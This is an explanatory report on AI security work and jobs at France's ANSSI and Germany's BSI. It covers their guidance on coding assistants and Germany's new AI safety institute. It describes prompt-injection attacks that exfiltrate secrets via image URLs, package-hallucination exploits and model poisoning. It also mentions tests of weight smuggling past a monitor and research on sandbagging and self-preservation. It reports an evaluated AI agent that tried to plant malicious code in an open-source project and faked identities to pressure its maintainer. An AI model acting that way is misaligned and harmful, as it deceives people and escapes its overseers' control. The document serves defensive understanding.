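# AI security careers at national cybersecurity agencies: ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany

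## National cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes

A national cybersecurity agency protects a country's computer systems from attack, beginning with the government's own. France's agency is ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information), and Germany's is the BSI (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, or Federal Office for Information Security). Both also work on AI security, which covers protecting AI systems from attack, countering attacks that use AI, and using AI to defend computer systems. They study how attackers can manipulate AI systems, publish advice on the subject and hire specialists in the field.

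An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their capabilities and risks. France and Germany now each have one, and both institutes draw on their national cybersecurity agencies. The French government announced INESIA in February 2025, and it coordinates existing bodies, including ANSSI. The German government formally announced AISI Deutschland, based in Berlin, on 31 August 2026. In its first phase, it relies on the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. ANSSI and the BSI also continue their own AI work, much of which addresses different questions from those the institutes study.

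### What the agencies do

Most of the agencies' work is older than the current interest in AI. It consists of prevention, incident response, certification and guidance. According to ANSSI's annual report, the *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the agency dealt with 3,586 security events during the year and confirmed in 1,366 of them that an attacker had succeeded in acting on the victim's systems. CERT-FR, ANSSI's national incident response centre, handles the response. ANSSI also issued 499 "security visas", its official marks for products and services that have passed its checks, and published 28 technical guides. Prevention is harder to count, but 1,263 organisations rehearsed a cyber crisis in one exercise in September 2025. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, called that number unprecedented but still modest for the country as a whole.

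Kühn (2025), one of the BSI's AI specialists, sums up the German office's work as prevention, detection and response in a set of slides titled *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, summarised the statutory aim of this work in 2024, under the law then in force, as keeping information available, intact and confidential. For a cybersecurity agency, harm therefore occurs when a system stops working, when someone alters data without permission, or when data reach a person who should not have them.

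The two agencies sit in different parts of government. ANSSI, founded in 2009, is a service of the Prime Minister and belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN). France assigns cyber defence and cyber offence to separate parts of the state, and ANSSI coordinates only the defence. But it meets the military cyber command and the intelligence services in a coordination centre for cyber crises. France relied on technical work with the centre's members when it publicly stated in April 2025 that Russian military intelligence had carried out a series of attacks on French targets.

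The BSI comes under the Federal Ministry of the Interior. Section 1 of the BSI Act, reproduced in LexMea's *BSI-Gesetz* (2025), makes it the central national body for information security and requires it to work from scientific and technical findings. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill of 29 May 2026, would let the federal police forces read, delete and alter data on systems from which an attack comes. It would give the BSI better means of detecting attacks, wider powers to have harmful traffic redirected, and a clearer legal basis for sending in incident response teams. The bill leaves intrusion into attackers' systems to the police, as the French model leaves it to bodies other than ANSSI, but the German police forces answer to the same ministry as the BSI.

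### The BSI's three strands of AI security

The BSI sorts its AI research by whether AI is the target of an attack, the attacker's tool or the defender's tool. Its public overview of the field, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains concrete tasks for each category.

The BSI uses the term "IT security for AI" for work where AI is the target. One task is testing the systems that recognise traffic signs for self-driving cars, which have to read a sign correctly in bad weather, or when the sign or the camera is dirty or damaged. The BSI has worked on requirements for AI in transport with Germany's technical inspection agencies since 2019. The BSI's idea of AI security is a little wider than the name suggests, because the disturbances in the traffic-sign example are random rather than deliberate, and an engineer would call handling them safety as readily as security.

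The strand on attacks by AI concerns ordinary computer systems whose attackers have better tools. The BSI has studied how AI is changing cyber threats and found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lower the barrier to entry for malicious activity. They help people write and alter malware and deceive victims with convincing messages, and they let attackers work faster and reach more targets. The BSI also found gains for defenders, for instance in analysing openly available intelligence.

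Security through AI means using AI for defence. The BSI uses it to re-examine cryptographic methods, and the hardware and software that carry them out, for new avenues of attack. A BSI team won two disciplines of a 2018 contest at the Conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems, and won the whole contest in 2020. Another project looked at machine learning as an aid to static code analysis, the search for flaws in a program's source code without running it. Both tasks involve looking for weaknesses much as an attacker would, but the BSI uses the results to adjust its security requirements.

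### What an AI safety institute does

The United Kingdom founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK Government gave it the task of preventing, as far as possible, sudden advances in AI from surprising the country or the wider world. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the responsible department said the new name reflected the institute's focus on AI risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Despite its new name, the institute is separate from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), though the two work closely together. In July 2026 the UK Government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that the institute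 would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

The AI Security Institute mainly tests leading AI models, which companies let it access before release. Its staff measure what the models can do in areas where misuse or malfunction could cause severe harm. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives two examples of these tests. For cyberattacks, the institute built more than 80 automated tests, which rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a human expert. Automated tests often underestimate what a model can do, so AI and cybersecurity specialists also test the model by hand. For loss of human control, the institute assembled 50 tasks to help assess whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet unaided. In one task, the model must smuggle out a model's weights,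 the numbers that make up a trained network, while it completes a legitimate job and a second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour.

Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that the institute cannot force a company to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release in response to its results, and that its access to models depends on the companies' cooperation. He sees a conflict there, because an institute that criticises a company too sharply may lose access to its next model. ANSSI and the BSI, by contrast, both hold regulatory powers in cybersecurity.

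Other states took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Ten countries, including France and Germany, and the European Union agreed on the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They commended efforts to create or expand public institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", that support safety research, testing or guidance. They also said they aimed to build an international network whose members might work together, for example by sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing evaluations.

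The text does not require anyone to found an institute, and its description is loose enough to include bodies quite unlike the British one, such as an institution that only helps to develop guidance. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the German institute as fulfilling a commitment that Germany made in Seoul, and notes that the decision to create it came more than two years later, on 8 June 2026.

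### One email assistant, two sets of questions

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model and lets it read and send company email. The assistant receives the employee's request and the text of the emails as one stream of words, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only process. In an attack that specialists call prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by sending a single ordinary-looking email containing a sentence that tells the assistant to find recent contracts and forward them to an outside address. The employee does not need to open the email. If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model processes the hostile sentence along with the rest and may carry it out.

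A cybersecurity agency and an AI safety institute would both take an interest in this assistant, and their questions would divide roughly as follows.

| Question | Who would normally ask it |
|---|---|
| Can a hostile message make the assistant leak data? | Both |
| Which mailboxes and files can it reach, and does a person approve what it sends? | Cybersecurity agency |
| If data leak, who notices, and how does the company recover? | Cybersecurity agency |
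| Can criminals use the underlying model to prepare cyberattacks? | Both |
| Can the model help someone to make a chemical or biological weapon? | AI safety institute |
| Can the model evade human control, or hide what it is able to do? | AI safety institute |

The agency asks about this company's installation. A leak of contracts breaches confidentiality, and most of the remedies are up to whoever sets up the system, such as giving the assistant less access, having a person confirm each outgoing message, and keeping records. Kühn presents similar advice, warning against blind trust in a language model's output and against running such systems without human oversight.

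A safety institute studies the model, which may be used in thousands of other products, so the company hardly matters to it. A cybersecurity agency would seldom examine whether a model could help someone make weapons. A model that gives a correct and usable answer to someone planning a biological attack has not malfunctioned in any sense covered by the BSI's statutory aim. The harm occurs entirely outside the computer system, which is still running with its data unaltered and its confidential files secure.

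Cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes both work on prompt injection. Britain's AI Security Institute counts it among the attacks that could lead AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, to pass on sensitive information, and it plans stronger attacks of its own to test the defences. Both kinds of organisation also work on the misuse of models for hacking. The institute measured the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and separately joined the NCSC in advising defenders on how to use advanced AI. Someone trained in attacking computer systems could do similar work on these problems in either kind of organisation.

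Cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes differ on alignment, which is how reliably an AI system behaves as its developers intend. A cybersecurity agency wants a person to approve an AI assistant's emails because an outsider may have manipulated the model, or because the model makes mistakes. The AI Security Institute has a further reason. It studies how people can keep control of AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned", that is, when the problem comes from the model itself. Human approval can serve both purposes up to a point, but it becomes less dependable if the model can recognise when someone is checking and behave well only then.

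The British institute studies whether a model might work against its operators unprompted. Its agenda includes tests for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model during an evaluation, and work on whether models would sabotage safety research, resist corrective training or act to preserve themselves. The BSI's research questions cover attacks on AI, attacks with AI and defence with AI, along with matters such as transparency and fairness, but none of them concerns a model that turns against its operators on its own. The agencies do not seem to take up such questions normally, though this is an inference from the work they list, not a limit they have stated.

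The work of AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies already overlaps. According to Wählisch, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating in July 2026 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch mentions no outside attacker, so the agent's conduct is a matter for people who study control and alignment. For the project's maintainers, it was also an attempted attack on their software, which is what cybersecurity agencies exist to deal with.

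The German government has begun to bring AI security and AI safety together in a new national institute. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (June 2026) defines security as protection against cyberattacks and safety as ensuring that models do not become dangerous to humanity. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the BSI handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, but the two agencies examine leading models together, and their concerns increasingly include loss of control over powerful systems.

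## The joint paper on AI coding assistants and the agencies' other AI guidance

On 4 October 2024 ANSSI and the BSI published *AI Coding Assistants*, a short joint paper in English. The BSI released the same text as *German-French recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants* (2024). A coding assistant is a large language model that writes code from a description or a half-finished program, usually through an add-on to the developer's editor. ANSSI (2024) noted that many public and private organisations already used such tools and expected them to become indispensable.

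The agencies wrote the paper for managers and developers in professional software development. They left out tools for building software with little or no code, assistants that do not use language models, and legal questions such as licence violations. For the general risks of language models, they referred readers to two earlier guides, one the BSI first issued in May 2023 and one ANSSI published in April 2024.

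The agencies expected assistants to help most with routine work. An assistant can write standard code such as sorting algorithms, propose tests, explain unfamiliar code to a new employee and keep documentation uniform. It can also help find and fix errors, a task that took developers more than 17 hours a week according to a 2018 report by the payments company Stripe. The agencies were less hopeful about translating old programs, for instance from Cobol, because models still made too many mistakes. They were also not convinced that assistants save time. In one provider's survey, developers felt more productive the more suggestions they accepted, but Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) found no significant reduction in the time programming tasks took. The agencies called for an independent study.

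### How an assistant can cause harm

The simplest risk is a leak, because whatever a developer types into a cloud-based assistant goes to the provider, which may use it to train later models if the contract permits. The text may contain details of the company's servers or API keys, which programs use like passwords to reach other services. The agencies advise companies to forbid private accounts for business code and to offer an approved tool, so that employees have less reason to use unapproved ones.

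Fluent output also encourages developers to trust assistants too much, an effect known as automation bias. The wording of a flawed solution can be as confident as that of a sound one, and a beginner may not see the difference. The agencies cite research in which many developers believed assistants were secure even though the tools regularly produced vulnerable code. Programmers who rely on an assistant for a long time may lose the ability to review code, so the agencies want teams to be able to keep working without AI, for example during an incident.

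The vulnerabilities come partly from the training data. Models learn from large collections of public code, including old programs, and repeat practices that specialists have since abandoned. One example is protecting stored passwords with MD5, which is so fast that someone who steals the password file can test enormous numbers of guesses. Pearce and colleagues at New York University (2022) found security flaws in about 40% of the programs they generated with GitHub Copilot, an early assistant. When the tool offered several solutions, about 39% of its top suggestions were insecure, and inexperienced users often trust the top one.

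Attackers can also use prompt injection against coding assistants, much as they can against an email assistant. An attacker hides instructions in the documentation of a software package, and the editor add-on passes that documentation to the model along with the developer's request, possibly without showing it to the developer. The model may then suggest a malicious command. It may also leak data without anyone running a command, by following hidden instructions to display an image from the attacker's server and put a secret, such as an API key, in the image's web address. When the editor loads the image, it sends the secret to the attacker. The agencies hold providers mainly responsible for preventing this, for instance by loading images only from trusted sources.

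A poisoning attack happens earlier. The attacker publishes insecure code where model developers collect training data, or alters the model's weights directly, and the finished assistant suggests insecure code to everyone who uses it. A company that only uses the assistant can do little to prevent this, but it can record which assistants and libraries it uses so that it can check whether it is affected once an attack becomes known.

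The agencies also advise companies to limit extensions that let an assistant act on a programmer's behalf, especially those that can read internal logs or email. They only briefly discuss criminals who use the same models to write malicious code.

### A package that does not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that they install from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Language models sometimes invent package names, an error called package hallucination, which an attacker can exploit in four steps.

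1. A developer asks an assistant for a program. The code that comes back imports a package with a plausible name that nobody has ever published.
2. An attacker who has put similar questions to the same model has seen the invented name come up, and registers it with malicious code inside.
3. The developer installs the package. Without the attacker, the installation would have failed with an error message. Now it succeeds, and the malicious code runs on the developer's machine, often during the installation itself.
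4. The developer builds the package into a product, which the company delivers to its customers.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first step happens. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which imported packages 2.23 million times. In 19.7% of those imports, the package did not exist, though the rate varied widely with the model, its settings and the programming language.

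The chain breaks at the third step if the developer checks an unknown package before installing it. The agencies recommend looking at when the package first appeared, how many people use it and how active its code repository is. A week-old package with hardly any users should raise suspicion. But an attacker can wait or fake popularity, so a list of permitted packages offers stronger protection. A system that enforces the list will refuse to install the invented package because its name is not on it.

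Reading the generated code offers limited protection, because the line that imports a malicious package looks like any other. Testing the program comes too late if the installation has already run the attacker's code. Two further recommendations limit the damage. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, keeps the malicious code away from the company's other systems. A software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, lets the company check afterwards which products contain the package.

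### Advice to managers and developers

The agencies say managers should carry out a risk analysis before they introduce an assistant. It should cover whether the provider is trustworthy and how the company will keep its API keys from leaking. The agencies also want managers to set clear rules on which tools employees may use with which data. A company can run an open model on its own machines for sensitive code.

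The agencies' most far-reaching advice to managers is to give code reviewers more staff or better tools if developers start writing code faster, because a security team of the same size will miss more flaws. They also suggest a trial period in which managers track figures such as the amount of new code and the security team's workload, since counting only the hours developers save would leave out much of the added security work.

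The agencies advise developers to keep sensitive information out of their requests, get training in the use of assistants and discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. Above all, developers should ensure that generated code is "checked and reproduced". Elsewhere the agencies ask developers to review and understand the code, so "reproduced" is probably a translation of the German *nachvollziehen*, which means to follow how something works.

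The paper draws on published research, and the agencies report no tests of their own, so its figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, not current ones. Most of the advice does not depend on the exact numbers. A list of permitted packages is worth having whether a model invents one package name in five or one in a thousand, since a single malicious package can compromise a product. The case for a much larger review team depends more on how often current models make mistakes, which a company would have to measure for itself.

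### When the assistant becomes an agent

In the paper, the model usually suggests code and a developer decides whether to use it. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs packages on its own, so the developer may never see the name of a package the model invented. The agencies' 2024 remark that assistants had limited ability to handle large codebases is also out of date.

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), published five months before the joint paper, is stricter on this point. One of its 35 recommendations bans running AI-generated code automatically in the development environment and adding it automatically to the company's code repository. ANSSI also strongly advises against using AI to write whole blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or the processing of sensitive data. Agents routinely run their own code to test it, so a company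 that strictly follows the ban on running code cannot use them normally. Running the agent in a separate sandbox would achieve much of the ban's purpose but would not satisfy its wording.

Two other recommendations in the guide apply better to agents. ANSSI advises against letting AI systems carry out critical actions on their own, such as making bank transfers or creating users with special privileges. It also advises companies to limit or prohibit automatic actions when a system handles outside material, such as emails or web pages. This advice clearly applies to a coding agent that looks up documentation on the internet.

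The reason for that caution remains. In November 2025 the BSI published a guide to evasion attacks, its term for prompt injection and related attacks. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the BSI considers agents especially at risk and knows of no single reliable defence. Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* also reports that the countermeasures make attacks harder and reduce the damage. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* (2026) quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

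If hidden instructions can override the operator's own, telling an agent to install only approved packages offers limited protection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud division AWS treat an operator's instructions as mere suggestions. They recommend "default-deny", under which the surrounding system refuses every action not expressly allowed. The agencies' list of permitted packages is a rule of this kind if the company's systems enforce it. Smith (2026), in *Autonomous AI coding agents demand a new security strategy*, likewise emphasises managing agents' access and keeping someone accountable for what they do.

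The 2024 advice on sandboxes, API keys and permitted packages therefore matters more with agents than it did with assistants. The advice that developers check all generated code is sound but harder to follow, because an agent can produce more code than its supervisor can read carefully. On 30 October 2026, ANSSI published a short guide for security professionals, *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* (Securing an agentic AI system).

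### Zero trust for language models

Zero trust is an older idea from network security. A traditional network checks people and devices at the boundary and largely trusts them once they are inside. A zero-trust network checks every request for access, including those from inside. The two agencies applied this idea to language models in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), which ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates to 11 August 2025. The paper is for system architects, operators and public authorities, and prescribes no particular technology. For a coding agent, its six principles would mean roughly the following.

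1. Authentication and authorisation: the agent has to identify itself to every service it uses and gets only the rights it needs. An agent that repairs a website has no access to the payroll.
2. Input and output restrictions: filters examine what goes into the model and what comes out, and might remove a link to an unknown server.
3. Sandboxing: the agent runs its code in an isolated environment, where a malicious package can do little harm.
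4. Monitoring, reporting and controlling: the operator records the agent's actions, receives a warning when something unusual happens and can stop it.
5. Threat intelligence: the operator keeps track of new methods of attack and adapts the defences.
6. Awareness: the people who build and use the system know how it can fail and do not take its answers on trust.

According to Kühn, the agencies pair each principle with risk scenarios and specific countermeasures. ANSSI (2026), in its summary of the paper, highlights limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions. The agencies wrote the principles to counter attacks, but several would also contain a model that caused damage without any attacker, since a sandbox restricts a harmful command regardless of why the agent ran it.

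### The Paris risk analysis and the limits of ANSSI's expertise

ANSSI led a broader study, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Agencies from 18 other countries, including the BSI, signed it. It covers all kinds of AI systems and sorts the attacks specific to them into poisoning, evasion and extraction. Extraction means recovering confidential material, such as training data or the model's parameters, from a finished system.

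Much of the analysis concerns more familiar dangers. An attacker may break into the servers that host the model, compromise a supplier's software library, or use the AI system to reach other systems, which is most serious where those control industrial machinery. Staff may rely on AI so heavily that nobody can take over when it fails. An attacker may also poison training data to make a model malfunction, but ANSSI and its partners note that this takes considerable effort. They mainly advise organisations to match a system's autonomy to the risk and to have people approve its actions where necessary.

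The agencies also asked governments for dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, "while clearly defining respective perimeters and responsibilities". Germany had no such institute when the BSI signed, but now that AISI Deutschland is operating, the BSI has to settle in practice how the two divide their responsibilities.

In its 2024 guide to generative AI, ANSSI had already stated that ethics, privacy, intellectual property, business secrecy and the protection of personal data lie outside its expertise. It refers readers to other bodies for these topics, including the French data protection authority CNIL and the BSI. It also leaves out data quality and model performance, which it regards as matters for the business that uses the system. These limits are not entirely strict, since the checklist in the Paris analysis includes personal data and the fair and ethical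 collection of data.

### A list of ingredients for AI systems

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a program, much as a food packet lists ingredients. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs and see at once which products contain that component. An ordinary SBOM is not designed to record what data an AI model was trained on or which earlier model its developers started with.

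The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, led by the BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN, set out to fill this gap. They published the concept in June 2025 as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The minimum contents followed in May 2026. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them in seven groups: the SBOM document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, the security measures and the performance indicators.

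Suppose researchers discover that someone has poisoned a popular open model. A company can search its SBOMs for that model and for models derived from it, because each model's entry should record its origins. The entry should also contain a hash, a short value computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. The company can compare hashes to tell whether it has the poisoned version. An SBOM author without access to the file has to enter the hash as unknown, which will often happen when a company uses a closed model over the internet.

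The list is voluntary, and the G7 agencies stress that it does little unless a company connects it to tools that scan for known vulnerabilities. The group also considered an entry for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help people judge how much damage the system could do if compromised. It left the entry out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety requirements. An SBOM can therefore meet the minimum and list every library in a coding agent without recording whether the agent may publish code without being asked.

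### The skills behind the documents

The joint paper on coding assistants names no individual authors. Writing it required knowledge of how companies build software, including how teams review code, store keys and choose packages. It also required wide reading, and the bibliography lists more than 40 items, from conference papers on data poisoning to industry surveys. The guidance involved little original experiment, unlike some of the BSI's other work, such as its tests of traffic-sign recognition.

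ANSSI's guide to generative AI draws more on traditional security engineering. It recommends separate environments for training, deployment and daily use, dedicated workstations for administrators, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident. Other recommendations also require knowledge of machine learning. The guide rules out storing models in the pickle format, because loading such a file can run hidden code. It also advises companies to train a model only on data that all its users are allowed to see, since the model may reproduce parts of that data and cannot apply different access rights to different users. A specialist in only security or only machine learning could easily overlook either problem.

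Writing the G7 documents also required diplomacy. Experts from seven countries worked on the minimum contents from August 2025 to February 2026 and had to reach consensus on every element. When the text appeared, ANSSI congratulated ACN and the BSI on negotiating it.

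## Germany: AI work and jobs at the BSI, and the new AI safety institute

The German government formally announced AISI Deutschland in Berlin on 31 August 2026. For now, the jobs are at the two agencies behind it, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA). The BSI had already been doing AI security work for years, much of it at an office far from Berlin.

### The Saarbrücken office

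The BSI has its headquarters in Bonn, but its AI units work in Saarbrücken, near the French border. The BSI opened its office there in 2021, on the campus of Saarland University. According to Kühn, about 30 people worked there in November 2025. One of the two AI units deals with security in AI. The other is called "assessment methods and technical support for digital consumer protection in AI".

Kühn does not say which unit does which work. Judging by their names, the security unit probably looks for new threats to AI systems, tracks how attackers use AI and develops defences. The assessment unit probably studies ways to make AI systems explainable and transparent, and helps consumers judge products that contain AI. The BSI's AI staff also develop criteria, methods and tools for testing whether a system is secure, advise the office's leadership on AI strategy, and sit on expert committees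 with partners in the EU and NATO.

The site suits the BSI's aim of close exchange with researchers. Pralle and colleagues note that Saarbrücken also has the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and two Max Planck institutes. But fewer than one in fifty of the BSI's roughly 1,700 employees worked in Saarbrücken in early 2026. Most BSI vacancies have little to do with AI.

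### What the AI law adds

The KI-MIG, the German law that assigns national tasks under the EU AI Act, adds official duties to the research. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and member states must decide who enforces them. The final text of the German law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dated 22 July 2026, makes the BNetzA the default market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and can act against unlawful ones. The law names other bodies for some systems, such as the financial regulator BaFin for AI that banks and insurers use directly in regulated business.

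The BSI's tasks are narrower and more technical. If its staff suspect that a high-risk system fails the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, they inform the responsible surveillance authority. For example, if they found that an attacker could manipulate software that screens job applicants, they would tell the BNetzA. The BNetzA would then decide whether to act and would report the result to the BSI. The two agencies also write joint rules for testing cybersecurity in high-risk systems, though BaFin writes separate rules for financial firms. The BSI contributes to European guidelines and technical standards on the same subject.

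The BSI is the notifying authority for biometrics, which means it authorises the testing bodies that assess high-risk biometric systems, such as facial recognition software. Germany's national accreditation body evaluates and monitors those testing bodies.

The BSI holds all these tasks provisionally. The KI-MIG gives them to Germany's market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, but Germany has yet to name that authority. The BSI performs the tasks until then and will keep them only if the government names it. The BSI's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2026), a statement on the draft law for a parliamentary hearing on 23 March, describes them simply as the BSI's own. The BSI also expected to lend its expertise to a new coordination centre for the AI Act at the BNetzA. The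 enacted law allows the centre to call in federal authorities case by case but does not name the BSI.

For an applicant, the law mainly means more work on test specifications and standards. The BSI can start a case against an unsafe AI product, but it cannot decide one under the KI-MIG.

### What the BSI's job advertisements ask for

Advertisements from the two AI units are hard to find, so other BSI posts have to serve as a guide. The closest to AI work in 2026 is *IT Security Analyst*, a permanent post in Bonn. The analyst's unit belongs to the Federal Security Operations Center, which examines log data and catches malware in email and web traffic. The analyst develops the patterns that software uses to recognise malware, and automates as much of this as possible, partly with AI. Experience with large language models and AI agents is one of several advantages for applicants. The analyst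 would use AI for defence and probably spend little time examining AI models for weaknesses.

Applicants must have finished, or nearly finished, a master's degree or an older German equivalent in a subject such as computer science, IT security, physics, mathematics or electrical engineering. They also need German at level C1 (the second-highest on the European scale) or above, and good English. The German requirement will exclude many foreign specialists who could do the technical work.

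Other BSI advertisements show the pay grades. *Desk Officer in the Division "Cyber Security in Civil Aviation"* (2026) offers a permanent post in Freital, near Dresden, at grade E 13 of the TVöD, the collective pay agreement for federal and municipal employees. *Desk Officer in the Critical Infrastructures Unit* (2026) offers a permanent post in Bonn at E 13 to E 14. *IT-Security Engineer im Digitalen Verbraucherschutz* (summer 2025) has the same pay range. That engineer tests consumer products for vulnerabilities, which is probably similar to the second AI unit's hands-on work.

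Under the pay table in force since May 2026, E 13 starts at roughly €4,900 a month before tax and rises to about €7,100 at step 6, the highest. New employees normally begin at step 1 and reach step 2 after a year. According to the BSI's careers FAQ, they can start as high as step 6 in justified exceptions, for instance if they have relevant experience. An experienced applicant therefore has good reason to ask about a higher step before signing, since the difference can exceed €2,000 a month. The BSI adds an allowance of €200 or €240 a month, as another BSI advertisement from early 2026 confirms.

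Permanent employees start with a six-month probationary period. After some time, they can apply to become civil servants if they meet further conditions, such as professional experience. The BSI offers 30 days of leave and lets staff work from home up to three days a week.

### Applying, vetting and nationality

The BSI accepts applicants of any nationality, but they may need to have lived in Germany for some time to pass the security check. Applicants with a foreign degree must show that it is equivalent to a German one. The BSI asks for an assessment from the Central Office for Foreign Education (ZAB), and a translation alone is not enough.

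The process takes about half a year.

1. The applicant completes an online form and uploads a cover letter, CV, certificates and references as a single PDF.
2. The BSI invites suitable candidates to an interview on their specialist knowledge and social skills. Candidates for management posts also attend an assessment centre.
3. The BSI usually decides within eight to ten weeks. Any offer depends on the security check.
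4. Germany's domestic intelligence service vets the candidate, which takes three to four months on average. The candidate can sign the contract only after a positive result.

Everyone at the BSI goes through at least the basic security check (Ü1). Some units require the extended check (Ü2) or the most thorough one (Ü3), both of which also cover the candidate's spouse or partner. The authorities consult the federal criminal register, the police and the intelligence services. The BSI recommends applying at least six months ahead so that candidates can move without a gap, for example from university into a first job. Students can apply before they graduate.

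### Routes for students

Students can join the BSI part-time. *Werkstudentinnen / Werkstudenten*, a BSI advertisement from spring 2025, offered posts of at least a year and a half in Freital, paid at grade E 7 plus the BSI allowance. Applicants needed C1 German and had to expect to stay enrolled for more than two years, so the posts suited students early in their degree. They also had to pass the extended security check, whereas the engineering post advertised that summer required only the basic one.

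The work consisted of literature research, organising small projects and preparing meetings for a unit that handles cooperation and policy. A student of machine learning would have gained little technical practice from it. A more promising option, mentioned in the same advertisement, is to write a bachelor's or master's thesis with the BSI's support, which requires a separate application. A thesis on attacks against language models, for instance, would fit the security unit's subject well, though the BSI does not promise a thesis place in any particular unit.

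### How AISI Deutschland came about

The National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create the institute. According to Wählisch, the issue had gained wider attention in Germany through a debate about whether attackers could use the AI model Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. That debate helps explain why the decision, as Pralle and colleagues understand it, was mainly about what advanced AI means for Germany's cybersecurity. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is also supposed to examine laws for use in a crisis.

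The Digital Ministry and the Interior Ministry set up the AI safety institute together as a "virtual" institute, with the BSI covering security and the BNetzA covering safety. A Digital Ministry spokesperson said in early August that this core was already working, and the formal announcement followed on 31 August. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) gives two examples of the institute's questions: how reliably an AI system works and how best to protect it from attack and misuse. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it can study a model and advise the government but cannot order a company to change anything.

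The government plans a second phase with more capacity and a wider range of subjects. The institute would then also assess the opportunities that advanced AI offers Germany and pass security findings on to businesses and civil society. Pralle and colleagues want it to cover specialised models too, such as those trained on genetic sequences, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. It would then need biologists as well as security specialists. They also warn that if the institute's remit is unclear, AI companies will hesitate to share unreleased models with it, because it might later acquire regulatory tasks.

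The site for the second phase is also undecided. Ministers chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the government. Saarland wants the institute in Saarbrücken, where both the BSI and the BNetzA have branch offices, and offered to cover its rent for a time. Bavaria proposed Munich, and members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. In Saarbrücken, the institute would be close to the BSI's AI units, but Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because much of its work will be advising ministries, sometimes on classified matters.

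The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a notice of 27 October, reports that the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding and intended to expand it step by step. The government does not appear to have named a head, published a budget or advertised jobs in the institute's own name by early December. The programme for the AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026), a panel in Berlin in September, listed BNetzA vice-president Daniela Brönstrup and Luise Kranich, who heads the BSI's department for technology strategy and information technology. Both are probably worth following for news of vacancies.

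### Pay and the legal form

Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger wants the institute to have "top expertise from world-class experts". Ordinary public-sector pay makes that difficult. If the institute became a federal authority like the BSI, it would normally use the same pay scales, and its managers could do little more to attract experienced recruits than start them at a higher step or add an allowance.

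A state-owned company would have more freedom over pay, since the public-sector pay agreements would not bind it in the same way. But the Besserstellungsverbot (roughly, "ban on better treatment") bars bodies that depend on federal funds from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. For example, an AI company might offer a language model tester twice the salary of an equivalent E 14 job at the BSI. The institute could not match that offer even as a company, because it could pay only roughly what the BSI pays.

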